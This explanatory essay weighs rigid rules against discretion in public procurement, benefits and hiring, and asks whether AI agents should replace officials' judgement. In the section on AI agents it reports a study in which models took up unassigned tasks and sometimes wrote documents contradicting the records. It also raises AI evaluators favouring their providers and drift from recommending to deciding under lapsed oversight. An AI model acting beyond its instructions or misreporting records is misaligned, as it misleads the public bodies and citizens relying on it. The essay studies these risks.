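# What rigid institutional rules protect against, and what is lost when AI agents get discretion

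## Rules, discretion and AI agents: the basic terms

Public bodies often buy goods and services, pay benefits and hire staff under rules that leave officials very little choice. A purchasing office may have to take the cheapest bid that meets the specification, even when everyone in the office expects the second-cheapest firm to do better work. Legislators accept this drawback because an official who is free to choose the better firm is also free to choose a relative's firm. Systems built on large language models can now read and judge bids, claims and job applications, so a government could replace a rule with judgement without leaving that judgement to an official. Whether it should depends on what the rule protected against and how much of that protection would remain.

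### Rules, standards and discretion

A rule is an instruction that determines the result from a few easily checked facts. A standard names the quality that matters and leaves the decision-maker to work out what it requires in each case. Discretion is the authority to choose among results by one's own judgement, within limits someone else has set. A standard gives the decision-maker discretion that a rule withholds, as the usual paired examples from procurement, benefits and hiring show.

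| Field | Rule | Standard | What the standard leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | The lowest compliant bid wins | The bid with the best value wins | How much extra quality justifies a higher price |
| Benefits | Households below an income threshold qualify | Households in hardship qualify | Which troubles count, and how severe they must be |
| Hiring | The top rank in an examination gets the post | The best candidate at interview gets the post | What makes one answer better than another |

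Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, points out that rules help line officials follow policy and help their superiors notice when they don't. But every rule applies to some cases it shouldn't, misses some it should cover, or both. Bell's example is a 1960 US aviation rule that barred pilots from flying for an airline once they reached 60, because the risk of a heart attack rises with age. Many pilots over 60 were safer than many younger ones, and reviewing each pilot's medical records would have separated safe pilots from unsafe ones more accurately. That review would have required an official to judge each pilot's heart risk, and airlines or unions could have pressured that official.

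Institutions sometimes turn a standard into a rule. The last step in deciding a US Social Security disability claim is to determine whether the economy has enough jobs that the claimant could still do. An adjudicator could debate that at length, so the Social Security Administration built a grid that gives a yes or no for each combination of age, education and physical capacity.

Few instructions remove all discretion. Even when a contract must go to the lowest compliant bid, someone has to write the specification and someone else has to decide which bids comply, so a tender can follow the rule exactly and still be written to favour one bidder. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* describes a study of 119,000 Hungarian government tenders in which researchers looked for subtle wording that corrupt actors used to favour particular bidders. Adding the text of the tenders to the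 researchers' model raised its accuracy from 77% to 82%.

### What the rules protect

Favouritism means giving a person or firm a better result for a reason the institution does not recognise, such as kinship, political party or payment. A clerk who moves a nephew up the housing list even once commits favouritism. A rule prevents it by removing the official's choice. If price alone decides who wins a contract, the official cannot award it to a favoured firm.

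Capture is lasting control of a public decision process by an interest that the process should regulate or serve impartially. A construction lobby that has picked the members of a roads authority's tender board for ten years has captured the board, even if no member ever takes a bribe. Rules are a weaker defence against capture, since a strong enough interest can try to change the rule itself. But winning a contested change to a published rule that binds its friends as well as its rivals is harder than winning over three evaluators in a closed room.

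Auditability is an outsider's ability to establish afterwards what a public body decided, on what grounds, and whether the law allowed those grounds. A losing bidder can check a lowest-price award against the bids and the specification, but checking a best-value award requires the evaluators' reasons and trust that those were their reasons at the time. In Bell's account, administrative law in the United States rests on related demands that agencies judge people by criteria announced in advance and keep their decisions open to outside review.

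A decision system can provide one of these protections without the others. One that no bidder could bribe might still give no usable explanation of its decisions, and one with complete logs might still be effectively controlled by the company that supplies it.

### Weber and Lipsky

In the German sociologist Max Weber's classic account of office-holding under general rules, an official occupies a post without owning it. The official has a superior, a salary, a defined area of responsibility and written procedures, and applies the same rules to everyone. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) explain that democracies need this because voters can trust a bureaucracy with power only if it faithfully carries out what their representatives enacted. Weber's ideal civil servant executes an order "exactly as if the order agreed with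 their own convictions", and bears little or no blame for a result that complied with the rules. Officials give up discretion in return for secure careers. This bargain works because officials have careers and freedom to lose, so superiors and courts can discipline them. An AI agent has no career and no fear of prison, so Schmitz and Bryson want every line of accountability to end in a human being.

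In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky studied frontline workers such as teachers, police officers and welfare caseworkers. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) summarizes his finding that these workers make policy as well as carry it out, because rules do not settle every case. Nobody can write instructions for every situation a caseworker will meet, so caseworkers use their own judgment, and their combined decisions are the policy the public actually gets. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) studied a system in which caseworkers could override a default decision about a household. The odds of an override were about 24% higher on Mondays than on other weekdays and about 24% lower at weekends. Unless the households that came up on Mondays were unusual, some of them got a different decision because of the day. Anyone who compares an AI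 agent with "the rule" should therefore ask whether the rule actually determines decisions in that office.

### Three kinds of automation

Officials and researchers use "AI" for very different kinds of software. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five classes. Three broader classes are enough for the question of who exercises discretion.

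Fixed code applies a rule by checking the file against conditions that a programmer wrote. Benefits platforms in several US states work this way, including Florida's ACCESS and Texas's TIERS, and they have typically failed because someone coded the policy wrongly. Correct code is still as blunt as the rule it applies. For example, Rystrøm and colleagues describe a condition that refuses benefits to anyone continuously unemployed for more than six months, which may exclude women who took maternity leave.

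A statistical score is a number that a model computes after learning from past records which features tend to go with which outcome. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Its model is a logistic regression, a fairly simple formula, so auditors can see how much each variable counts. Some other models can't be inspected this way. Amazon scrapped a CV-screening model, trained on ten years of CVs, that marked down applicants who mentioned women's colleges or sports. The model had no single line that an auditor could have found and removed to fix this.

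An AI agent is a system built on a language model that reads material, decides on steps and acts on them, rather than executing fixed code. Its developers take a model trained on all kinds of text, connect it to tools such as databases and forms, and instruct it in ordinary language. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent, but it shares some of the risks. For example, New York City's MyCity chatbot wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Estonia is making its government chatbot, Bürokratt, more like an agent by letting it query the state's data systems while it handles a request.

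Only the agent can itself exercise open-ended discretion. Suppose a claimant writes that a flood destroyed her pay records and that her brother, who has no income, has moved in. Fixed code has no field for a flood. A score may draw on hundreds of variables, but its designers chose those variables and the one outcome it predicts before the letter arrived, so the letter matters only if it changes a variable. An agent instructed to pay "where refusal would cause hardship" can treat the flood as relevant, accept a bank statement in place of the payslips, and decide what hardship means for a household with a new member. Earlier automation mostly moved such choices from caseworkers to system designers, who made them once for everybody. Kozachek and Srivastava make the same distinction between agents and earlier automation, and add that the agent faces the same open-ended cases as a caseworker but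 lacks a caseworker's professional norms, accountability and local knowledge.

An agent that can use discretion may still use it badly. Kozachek and Srivastava built four simulated public-service workplaces, such as a city's participatory budget and a hospital's ward plan, and filled them with records containing gaps and pending decisions that a careful reader could resolve. They ran ten language models 2,400 times. Under vague instructions, the agents read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. With an explicit instruction to summarise the files, 86% produced something, and only half had read what they were summarising. A further test prompted the models to look at the files and "see what needs doing". Claude Sonnet 4.5 took up one of the open issues in 87% of its runs, far more than the other models, and wrote something that contradicted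 the records in 35%. Most of the models were small or already dated, so these rates are a poor guide to the best agents of late 2026. The method is likely to stay useful for longer, and a public body can run it on its own files before buying an agent.

### The ladder of delegation

How much discretion an agent has in practice depends on what the public body lets it do with its judgement. At the lowest level, the system only summarises, turning a 200-page bid into two pages. With progressively more discretion, it flags the bid for a closer look, scores it 71 out of 100 for quality, recommends a winner, or decides the award, which then goes out unless somebody objects. An AI evaluator is any agent or model that scores, ranks or recommends bids, claims or applicants, whether or not a person signs the decision. The signature matters less than it seems to, because a summary that omits one paragraph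 can make a bid lose, and an official who signs three hundred recommendations a day is not choosing among them.

Most current government uses of AI involve little discretion. *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (Global Government Forum, 2026) reports that the federal inventory of AI uses grew from 1,757 entries in 2024 to 3,611 in 2025. Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 2025 entries, and common uses include summarising, spotting patterns and making predictions. In procurement, Open Contracting Partnership's *AI in public procurement* lists 37 government uses around the world, most of which extract data, classify spending, answer questions or look for warning signs.

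Brazil's Alice system only flags purchases for auditors, but it has had a large effect. It checked nearly 191,000 federal purchases in 2023 and triggered 203 audits, according to the OECD, and it cut the average length of an audit from 400 days to eight. Alice has little discretion of its own, because it works from about 40 predefined types of risk and leaves the verdict to auditors. On the Open Contracting Partnership's list, only South Africa's entry clearly scores suppliers for contract awards, using algorithms that combine competence with socioeconomic criteria. Another entry, a tool on trial in Tempe, Arizona, doesn't fit on any rung. It drafts the evaluation criteria for tenders, so it helps set the standard that human evaluators will later apply.

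In benefits and tax, officials describe agents as help for staff. FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (2026) reports that the US tax agency is piloting an agent for "rote" work after possible fraud cases have come up. Veterans' benefits officials have promised that AI will not replace human claims processors, but a member of Congress passed on staff complaints that the tools produce wrong information (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*).

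The upper rungs are mostly plans. Albania intends its AI system Diella to oversee the technical specifications for tenders and the evaluation of bids, but the government promises in its announcement, Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, that humans will still make the decisions. The United Arab Emirates wants to convert half of its government operations, services and tasks to agentic AI within two years, under the slogan "Human leads, AI enables", according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). A target of that size will make the slogan hard to follow, because people take time to check things. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager at the US Department of Agriculture, said in a speech that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after staff cuts, as Will reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop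 is 'untenable' due to cuts* (2026). Rojas was talking about IT rather than benefit awards, and would give such agents minimal privileges and monitor them continuously. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, speaking at the same event, wanted to keep a human in the loop.

Outsiders often cannot tell which rung a system has reached. Only 6 of 36 OECD countries keep an open register of government algorithms and only 11 audit systems after deployment, according to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government*. Approval also tends to be a single event. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials, who described compliance units that step in when a project starts or changes and then step back. Under that arrangement, an agent approved to recommend can end up making decisions simply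 because its supervisors stop disagreeing with it.

### Three positions

There are three positions on how much discretion AI agents should have. Defenders of rigid rules would keep criteria such as the lowest bid, the income threshold and the examination rank, and use AI at most to gather and check the facts those rules need. Advocates of AI discretion reply that an agent has no relatives to favour and can read the thousandth file as closely as the first, so governments could apply standards they have not trusted officials to apply. Others agree that the rules are too blunt but would give the judgement to officials who sign their names, state their reasons and can lose their jobs, and would limit AI to tasks that need little discretion. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) leans towards this last view, treating language models as diagnostic tools for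 human staff and warning against giving them authority to decide cases.

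## The case for rigid rules

Most defenders of rigid rules would grant that an honest and able official makes better decisions by using discretion than by following a rule. Their concern is how other people behave once an official has a choice to make, because somebody gains from each choice and the sums are large. Public purchasing alone accounts for about 13% of GDP in OECD countries, according to the OECD's *Integrity in public procurement* (2026), which cites estimates that 8% to 25% of global public investment is lost to corruption and mismanagement.

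### A rule leaves an official less to sell

The economist Jean Tirole built the standard model of how officials come to sell their decisions. His *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, revised and published 1986) describes an organisation with three levels. A principal wants work done, an agent does it, and a supervisor watches the agent and reports to the principal. (The "agent" here is a person or a firm, not an AI agent.) In procurement, the principal might be a ministry, the agent a contractor, and the supervisor the official who evaluates the contractor.

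In one of Tirole's examples, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The principal can count the parts but can't tell which are faulty, so an engineer checks a sample and reports the number of faults. The engineer could understate that number. But if nobody can make secret payments, the principal pays the engineer the same wage whatever the report contains. The engineer then has no reason to lie, and the principal can dock the worker's pay for each fault.

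Secret payments ruin the arrangement. Suppose an honest report would cost the worker $50. Any bribe between zero and $50 then leaves both the worker and the engineer better off if the engineer reports no faults. The principal learns nothing from the reports and would do better not to hire an engineer. Tirole calls this an extreme case. If the principal later observes something that depends on quality, such as how many parts customers send back, the principal can tie part of the engineer's pay to it, and the supervision is worth something again.

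A bribe can be a job rather than cash. Tirole mentions defence contractors who hire the civil servants they used to deal with, and who can always say they wanted the person's talent. Such favours depend on trust, which grows with time, so he expected organisations to rotate their supervisors. He saw France's corps of mobile senior civil servants as an example.

The worker and the engineer can make their bargain only because the engineer controls evidence that the principal cannot see. A principal with a copy of the sample results would ignore a false report, so nobody would pay for one. Similarly, an official who opens bids in public and must accept the lowest cannot hide or distort the prices, because everyone in the room has heard them. Tirole concluded that organisations exposed to collusion tend to run on impersonal rules, even though these rules leave unused what people in the middle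 ranks know. For example, a factory may forbid a foreman to excuse an absence even when only the foreman knows that the worker had a good reason.

### How far one mark can move a tender

Many tenders combine a price, which anyone can check, with a quality mark, which an evaluator decides. Suppose a city uses this formula:

Score = price weight × (lowest price / price) + quality weight × (quality / 100)

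Firm A bids 100. Firm B, which belongs to a friend of the evaluator, bids 110. Both merit a quality mark of 70. If price carries 60 points and quality 40, the honest scores are:

A = 60 × (100/100) + 40 × 0.70 = 88.0

B = 60 × (100/110) + 40 × 0.70 = 82.5

B trails by about 5.5 points. Each quality mark is worth 0.4 of a point, so the evaluator has to add about 14 marks to B's 70 to close the gap. An 84 for a firm that deserved 70 is wrong, but a losing bidder would struggle to prove it.

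With price weighted at 90% and quality at 10%, A scores 97.0 and B scores 88.8. Each quality mark is now worth a tenth of a point, so B would need 82 more marks to match A. Only 30 more are available, and even a perfect quality score of 100 would leave B at 91.8. In general, B needs 9.09 × (price weight / quality weight) extra marks, where 9.09 is the percentage of the price score that B loses by bidding 110. The number needed drops below 30 once quality carries about 23% of the total.

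| Price / quality weights | A's honest score | B's honest score | Extra marks B needs | Can B's mark alone flip the award? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | 97.0 | 88.8 | 82 | No |
| 80 / 20 | 94.0 | 86.7 | 36 | No |
| 75 / 25 | 92.5 | 85.7 | 27 | Yes |
| 60 / 40 | 88.0 | 82.5 | 14 | Yes |
| 50 / 50 | 85.0 | 80.5 | 9 | Yes |

These figures keep A's mark fixed at 70. An evaluator who can also lower A's mark can still give B the contract at 90/10, but only with a gap of 82 marks between two equally good firms, such as 100 for B and 18 for A. A court would easily recognise those marks as manipulated. If quality carries less than about 8% of the weight, B loses even with 100 marks to A's zero.

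The protection can also block a bidder who earned a high score. If B's work really deserves a 95, B scores 92.5 and wins the contract under the 60/40 formula but scores 91.3 and loses to A under the 90/10 formula, which treats an earned 95 the same as a bought one.

Economists have studied how a buyer should weight quality and price when the evaluator may be corrupt. *Auction Design and Favoritism* (Laffont and Tirole, 1989) points out that an auction's designer can favour a bidder by biasing the quality marks or distorting the weights. *Competitive Procurement with Corruption* (Burguet and Che, 2004) studies an evaluator who takes bribes and has a lot of room to manipulate the marks. The best firm then sometimes loses, because bribery makes it too expensive for that firm to guarantee a win. The buyer's best response is to give quality less weight relative to price, which supports the defenders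 of rules.

Huang and Xia (2019) found that when the evaluator favours an inefficient firm, a scoring formula that deters corruption may also leave the buyer with a quality level nobody wanted. The buyer may do better to overstate the importance of quality, so a heavier price weight isn't always the answer. But they also found that with such an evaluator, scoring loses its usual advantage over an auction with a minimum quality threshold, which is close to the old rule that the lowest compliant bid wins.

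### A rule gives people less to lobby for

Giving officials discretion can waste time even if they would never take a bribe. Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, considered employees who can't easily change jobs and whose contracts don't compensate them for what managers decide later. If managers have discretion, these employees will waste time trying to sway them. Milgrom advised limiting discretion most where a decision shifts a lot of money or status between people but makes little difference to the organisation.

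The choice between A and B fits that description. Either firm's survival may depend on the contract, while the city would get the same quality from both and pay 10 more for B. A place in a housing queue is similar. Hiring fits less well. Patients care a great deal about which surgeon a hospital hires, so Milgrom's test doesn't justify filling that post by a crude rule.

Milgrom and the economist John Roberts extended the argument to governments in a chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990). They thought honest, wise officials with good incentives could reduce or even eliminate corruption. Lobbying is harder to get rid of. An incorruptible official could try to ignore it, but officials who want the best result can't credibly promise to disregard useful information once they have it. For example, a manager may want to motivate staff by promising to promote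 the most productive worker. But when the post opens, the manager will prefer whoever looks best qualified for it. The staff foresee this, so they spend time improving their credentials when they should be working.

Officials also rely on information from people who stand to gain or lose from their decisions. The US Congress, for example, has to ask the armed forces what they need, and Milgrom and Roberts doubted that anyone could separate real security concerns from rivalry between the services and the career ambitions of the officers who testify.

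A rule lets an official promise to ignore lobbying and keep that promise. If the lowest compliant bid wins, a firm that meets the specification can improve its chances only by cutting its price, which benefits the public. But an official who must ignore lobbying will also miss useful information. Milgrom and Roberts counted this loss as a further cost of lobbying, and they recommended weighing the costs of discretion against its benefits rather than abolishing it.

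### A stranger can check the result

Anyone with the bids and the formula can recompute A's 97.0. Under the 60/40 formula, they can check the arithmetic but not whether B deserved an 84. Tirole argues that a rule is easy to enforce because it is supposed to be absolute. He describes the familiar clerk who agrees that the rule shouldn't apply in your case but applies it anyway. The clerk's answer is exasperating, but a superior can check it without knowing anything about you.

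A losing bidder can do the same, and has a stronger motive than any superior. Joshua Kroll makes a similar point about bank loans in Brookings' *Why AI is just automation*. A banker with discretion can lend to a promising applicant who fails the formal criteria, but this flexibility often helps the well connected. When the bank uses a score and a cutoff, an outsider can check each decision against the rule without guessing what the banker was thinking.

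Openness also helps cartels. Firms in a cartel agree in advance who will win, but each is tempted to break the agreement by bidding lower. If the authority publishes every bid, the others find out at once and can retaliate. The OECD's *Competition and Corruption in Public Procurement* (2026) warns that highly standardised and fully transparent procedures can make this coordination easier, while discretionary ones give a cartel less to monitor but leave more room for corruption. It suggests that authorities think carefully about how much they disclose and when. A city that withholds the losing bids for this reason makes it harder for a stranger to check the award.

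### An official can refuse a minister

Suppose a minister calls the evaluator and asks for B to win. If the law requires "best value", the evaluator has to argue about merit with someone who controls promotions, and the minister can always claim to honestly prefer B's work. If the law instead requires the lowest compliant bid, the evaluator can reply that A made it and must get the contract, and the minister must then drop the matter or ask a subordinate to break the law.

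Tirole noted that in his model supervisors may also collude with the people above them at the expense of the person at the bottom, especially when that person is there only briefly. Rules protect the weakest party in such cases. A conscript, for example, serves for a year or two among officers who will deal with one another for decades, and a suspect is in much the same position before the police and the courts.

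Tirole gave another reason to restrict a supervisor's discretion over dismissals. Even a supervisor who knows exactly how hard each worker tries may fire one out of dislike, or use the threat of firing to extract favours, including sexual ones, so better information about effort doesn't prevent these abuses.

### The author of a rule may not know whom it will help

Writing a rule is itself a decision that people will try to influence. Milgrom and Roberts argued that people will try less hard to influence it if legislators settle the rule long before anyone applies it, when nobody can predict who will gain. They added that changing the rule must be slow and difficult, or must require the consent of nearly everyone affected. Otherwise the losers will reopen the question as soon as they find out they have lost.

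People can often predict who will gain from a rule. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, Stanford's hospital system ranked its staff by a points formula. Kroll reports that the formula put far more weight on the risk of dying from an infection than on the risk of catching one. Only five of the hospital's 1,300 resident doctors made the first group, behind hundreds of senior staff working from home. When somebody pointed this out, the team in charge added two more residents. The formula favored senior staff without mentioning them, and anyone who had compared it with the staff list could have foreseen the result.

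Procurement has a worse version of the problem, because the official who writes a specification usually knows the market and can tailor the wording to one firm. Suppose the city is buying batteries, and A's weigh five kilograms while B's weigh four. A weight limit of four and a half kilograms disqualifies A. B is now the lowest compliant bidder at 110 and wins under the strictest possible rule, although nobody has changed a quality mark. *Competition and Corruption in Public Procurement* describes the same manipulation of qualification criteria, such as the experience a bidder must have.

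Tailoring can also sustain a cartel. Lambert Mogiliansky and Kosenok (2008) modelled repeated bidding between two firms, with an official who chooses the selection criteria. The firms take turns winning, and each time the official adjusts the criteria to suit the firm whose turn it is. The arrangement works regardless of the firms' costs or what the public needs that year.

Defenders of rules can partly reply that a specification is public, so rival firms can read it before they bid, and A can ask why half a kilogram matters. An inflated quality mark appears only after bidding closes, explained in the evaluator's own words. The reply works when A notices the problem and somebody independent hears the complaint, but not when A is part of the cartel.

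### Why governments adopted these rules

Governments mostly adopted such rules in response to visible abuses. *Auctions vs. Negotiations* quotes Laffont and Tirole's observation that most military and government purchasing regulations go to great lengths to curb favouritism. As early as 1809, a United States law required the Treasury, War and Navy departments to buy on the open market or to advertise for proposals first. In 1861 Congress made advertising the general requirement, with exceptions for emergencies and personal services.

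Sealed bidding grew out of these laws. Each firm submits a sealed bid by a deadline, and an official opens all the bids together in public. The seal stops the official from telling one firm what another has offered, and the public opening makes it hard to lose or alter a bid afterwards. The agency must then choose among responsible firms whose bids conform to the invitation, and it may consider only price and price-related factors that it announced beforehand.

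For much of the nineteenth century, the party that won an American election gave federal jobs to its supporters and expected them to pay back part of their salaries. In 1881 Charles Guiteau, who believed the party owed him a diplomatic post, shot President James Garfield. The Pendleton Act, which followed in January 1883, required open, competitive examinations for the posts it covered and required departments to appoint from among the candidates with the highest grades. It also barred officials from dismissing employees for refusing to give money or political service, which gave clerks grounds to refuse a party boss's demands.

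At first the Act covered only about a tenth of federal jobs, and presidents could extend it by order. Several did so shortly before leaving office, knowing it would protect the people they had appointed without an examination.

In the mid-twentieth century, American caseworkers could refuse aid to a mother if they judged her home "unsuitable", and several southern states used this power to exclude Black families. Lawyers and welfare activists wanted the law to guarantee benefits to anyone who met published conditions. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court treated welfare as such an entitlement and required a hearing before officials could cut it off. A claimant with an entitlement doesn't have to seem deserving to a caseworker. The conditions can still be cruel, and legislators can withdraw the entitlement, as Congress did for family cash assistance in 1996.

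### Do these reasons apply to a machine?

Defenders of rules think most of their case still holds when an AI evaluator replaces the official. In the 60/40 tender, 14 extra marks give B the contract whether the evaluator took a bribe, fell for a well-written bid or made an honest mistake. A 90/10 formula keeps any of these from giving B the contract, so a city that adopts it doesn't need to know what might go wrong with its evaluator.

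Of these arguments, the one about lobbying may apply best to AI agents, because Milgrom and Roberts assumed an honest and intelligent authority, which is what advocates of AI discretion promise. An agent that will consider any relevant fact gives every bidder a reason to supply facts that look relevant. Bidders can now use language models to produce them with little effort, so they might lobby an agent harder than they lobbied an official.

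Someone on the public body's side still chooses the agent's instructions, the weights and the documents it reads. Kroll argues that designing an automated system is itself an exercise of discretion. A firm that can't bribe the agent may try to bribe the person who configures it. That person would have the engineer's role in Tirole's model, with more decisions to sell than any single evaluator had.

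The main objection is that part of the case for rigid rules assumes a human with something to gain. Tirole's engineer lies for a share of the $50. An AI agent has no bank account, no relatives to favor and no hope of a job with the contractor. Tirole showed that a supervisor whose income doesn't depend on the report has no reason to falsify it, and that the principal can then use everything the supervisor knows. An agent that nobody can pay meets this condition without a special contract. If bribery of the evaluator was the only reason to keep the weight on quality at 10%, the city could raise it to 40% and let B win when B is better.

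The objection is strong when the concern is bribery, but weaker when it is pressure from ministers. An agent has no career for a minister to threaten, but it also has no reason of its own to refuse a new instruction, so a minister who can change its instructions doesn't need threats.

Marks from an evaluator without motives are also no easier to check. If a city replaced B's friend with an AI agent, it would remove one reason for a false 84, but the city would still have to show firm A that 84 was the right mark.

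## Two cases for discretion: by AI agents, and by accountable officials

Under the 90/10 formula, firm B loses the contract even when its work has earned a 95. Some people would let an AI agent correct results like this one and others would trust only an official to do it, but both groups agree about what is wrong with the rule.

### What both camps hold against rules

The philosopher Barry Lam argues for more discretion in *Fewer Rules, Better People* (2025), which the economics site Econlib summarises with long quotations. In one of Lam's stories, a woman wanted coffee for a conference session she was hosting at 9:30, but her institution made her order all catering from one vendor, which took no orders before 10:00. The vendor passed its coffee orders to a Starbucks around the corner. She asked to buy from the Starbucks directly, but an administrator refused because it was against the rules.

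The rule presumably existed to stop staff from steering orders to their friends. It blocked a purchase that carried no such risk, since the same shop would have made the coffee either way.

Rules also miss cases they should catch, and people can deliberately avoid them. Suppose a public body must advertise any purchase above $25,000, and a buyer who doesn't want rival bids splits a $40,000 order into two of $20,000, each of which complies. The rule maker now has to ban splitting, define it, and make an exception for the buyer who really needed a second batch. According to Lam, as reported by Econlib, this is how mistrust turns one rule into pages of subsections.

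The last complaint is that an administrator who enforces a bad rule correctly never has to defend the result. Lam thinks we should fear this "by-the-book bureaucrat" as much as a tyrant. A story about a cup of coffee is weak support for that, though the comparison is easier to believe of someone who refuses a disability claim. Publishers Weekly's review of the book, *Fewer Rules, Better People*, calls the argument "mostly anecdotal". Stories about harmless purchases don't show how many corrupt ones the same rule prevented.

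Steven Kelman, a Harvard professor of public management, argued in *Procurement and Public Management* (1990) that when the US government bought computers, rules meant to prevent collusion between vendors and officials also stopped buyers from using what they knew about suppliers. A private company holds a late delivery against a contractor the next time it buys. Federal buyers had to concentrate on the written proposal, so a poor performer that wrote good proposals could keep winning contracts.

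According to GCN (2007), the book brought Kelman to the notice of the Clinton administration, which gave him a part in its reforms. Kelman later described their strategy as making procurement "less rulebound". Thirty years on, another administration is trying to do the same. Lam's explanation is that the pressure to remove discretion is always stronger than the pressure to grant it, because a single exploited loophole can make a whole institution legalistic, while reform takes generations. Kelman made a similar point about voters in *The Renewal of the Public Sector* (1990), complaining that hardly anyone cares how well public agencies perform. If so, few people will object when an official responds to a scandal by adding a form that slows purchasing.

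### The American rewrite

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs most US federal purchasing. In April 2025, President Trump's order *Restoring Common Sense to Federal Procurement* called for rewriting the FAR to contain only provisions that are required by statute or essential to sound procurement. *FAR Overhaul*, the government's list of questions and answers, says that thousands of mandates had kept contracting officers from exercising "real discretion". Much of the advice that used to be compulsory is now in optional buying guides. Kevin Rhodes, who runs federal procurement policy, told a conference that officers should consider anything the FAR doesn't forbid, according to Nextgov's *Acquisition overhaul is providing needed ‘discretion’ for tech adoption, procurement chief says* (2026).

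Agencies have been using the new text since 2025 through temporary deviations from the old one. The FAR Council, which writes the regulation, has begun to make the changes permanent. By late September 2026, it had started eight of the 12 rulemakings it needs and had given no date for final rules, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

How much the rewrite removed is harder to establish than officials suggest. MeriTalk reports that, by their count, it cut about 500 pages, a quarter of the rulebook, and roughly 2,700 uses of "shall" and "must". In *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026), Mansfield, who spent decades in defence contracting, found that uses of the two words fell from 9,735 to 6,970, which matches the official claim. He then picked ten of the deleted sentences at random. In seven cases the requirement survived elsewhere or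 in different words. The other three deletions removed a requirement that no statute imposed, but only one of those requirements had been a burden, and a presidential order had already ended it before the rewrite began. Mansfield puts the number of burdensome requirements removed at nearer 27 than 2,700. Ten sentences are a small sample, and three out of ten is compatible with anything from about 180 to 1,800 requirements actually removed, but it is hard to reconcile with 2,700.

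A few of the changes do shift power to officials. The Office of Management and Budget, OMB (2026), lists two of them:

- A one-page tip sheet would replace five pages of directions for written acquisition plans, and officers could plan orally where appropriate.
- When the government cancels a contract and the firm claims more than $2 million in settlement, officials would decide from the risk whether to involve auditors. They have had to do so every time.

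Agencies could also choose whether to announce awards above $5.5 million, though they would still have to post them on the government's contracting website, according to National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026). Each change saves time but removes something an outsider could have used, as when an oral plan leaves an auditor with no document to read.

Other proposals would add checks on officers' discretion. Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026) describes a proposal under which a firm that protests to the agency itself could receive redacted copies of the agency's technical evaluation and award decision. The law firm Schwabe points to a new mandatory order of preference, which narrows officers' choice by requiring them to try existing government-wide contracts for commercial products before anything else.

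The most ambitious proposal would make every FAR section that no statute requires expire after four years unless the Council renews it. This comes close to answering Lam, because a rule's defenders would have to win again every four years. But it also weakens rules that protect people. Schwabe's example is the "Rule of Two", which reserves a contract for small businesses when at least two of them are likely to bid at fair prices. Statute requires it only for smaller purchases, so large firms that dislike it on bigger contracts could lobby against renewal instead of having to win a repeal. Lobbyists would also know in advance when each rule was due to expire, which is the opposite of the slow, difficult change that Milgrom and Roberts recommended.

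The rewrite also leaves a gap in the rules on AI. *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that in October 2026 no federal acquisition rule governed how agencies may use AI when they evaluate bids. Other laws may still limit this use, but an officer who follows Rhodes's advice could reasonably conclude that the FAR permits an AI evaluator. Discretion meant for contracting officers could then pass to software without anyone having decided that it should.

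### The case for an AI agent

Advocates of AI discretion promise an evaluator that nobody can bribe, because it has no interests of its own. Albania's government made a similar promise when it gave Diella the title of minister. The argument extends beyond cash bribes to favours. Organisations that rotate their supervisors to prevent such favours, as Tirole expected, lose what each supervisor has learned. A public body could use an agent with no memory of past dealings for every tender, and still give it each firm's full delivery record. Kelman's buyers could then have the knowledge he wanted them to have, without the friendships that worried legislators.

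An agent with no interests can still be biased. A model can favour long bids or familiar company names without gaining anything by it. Schmitz and Bryson also raise the possibility that AI systems lean towards the interests of the companies that provide them, which would matter a lot in a tender for cloud computing.

An agent can also apply one judgement to every file. Where caseworkers decide differently from day to day, or one office is stricter than the next, a single agent with one set of instructions should make outcomes depend less on luck. But everyone then faces the same mistakes. Suppose evaluators wrongly reject one good applicant in ten, and a good applicant tries three agencies. If three officials make their errors independently, all three will reject her about one time in a thousand. If the agencies share an agent, whatever in her file causes one wrong rejection will cause all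 three, and her chance of being rejected everywhere stays near one in ten.

The advantage of AI agents that is hardest to dispute is how much they can read. An agent can read every appendix of every bid, and the delivery reports that other agencies wrote about the same firms. Officials may soon have little choice but to use such help, because applicants have AI too. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, warn that if powerful AI spreads quickly outside government, the state could lose its legitimacy and ability to govern.

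But an AI agent can read only what somebody has written down. Econlib traces Lam's argument for discretion to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that useful knowledge is scattered among people who know the conditions of a particular time and place. A school caretaker may know which heating firm answers the phone on a Sunday in January. If the caretaker records it, the agent can use it, but a firm would then have a reason to pay the caretaker to write a false note about a rival. That would put the caretaker in the position of Tirole's engineer. An official who relies on private knowledge has the same problem, so it weakens both cases for discretion. It weakens the case for AI agents more, because advocates promised to remove the person with something to sell from the process.

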